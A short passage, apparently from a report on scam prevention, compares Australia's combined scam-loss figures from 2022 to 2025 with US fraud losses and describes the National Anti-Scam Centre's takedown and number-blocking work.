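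None of these studies tested a shared register. The closest example is Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre, which combines reports from five sources. Scamwatch's *Targeting scams report* shows that combined losses fell from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.0 billion in 2024. They rose 7.8% in 2025, to A$2.18 billion. Reported fraud losses in the United States rose from nearly $9 billion in 2022 to $15.9 billion in 2025, so Australia's measures probably helped. The effect of the shared reports is hard to separate from that of the centre's other work. In 2025, according to Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, the centre had more than 7,500 scam web addresses taken down and passed over 4,000 phone numbers to telecoms companies for blocking.
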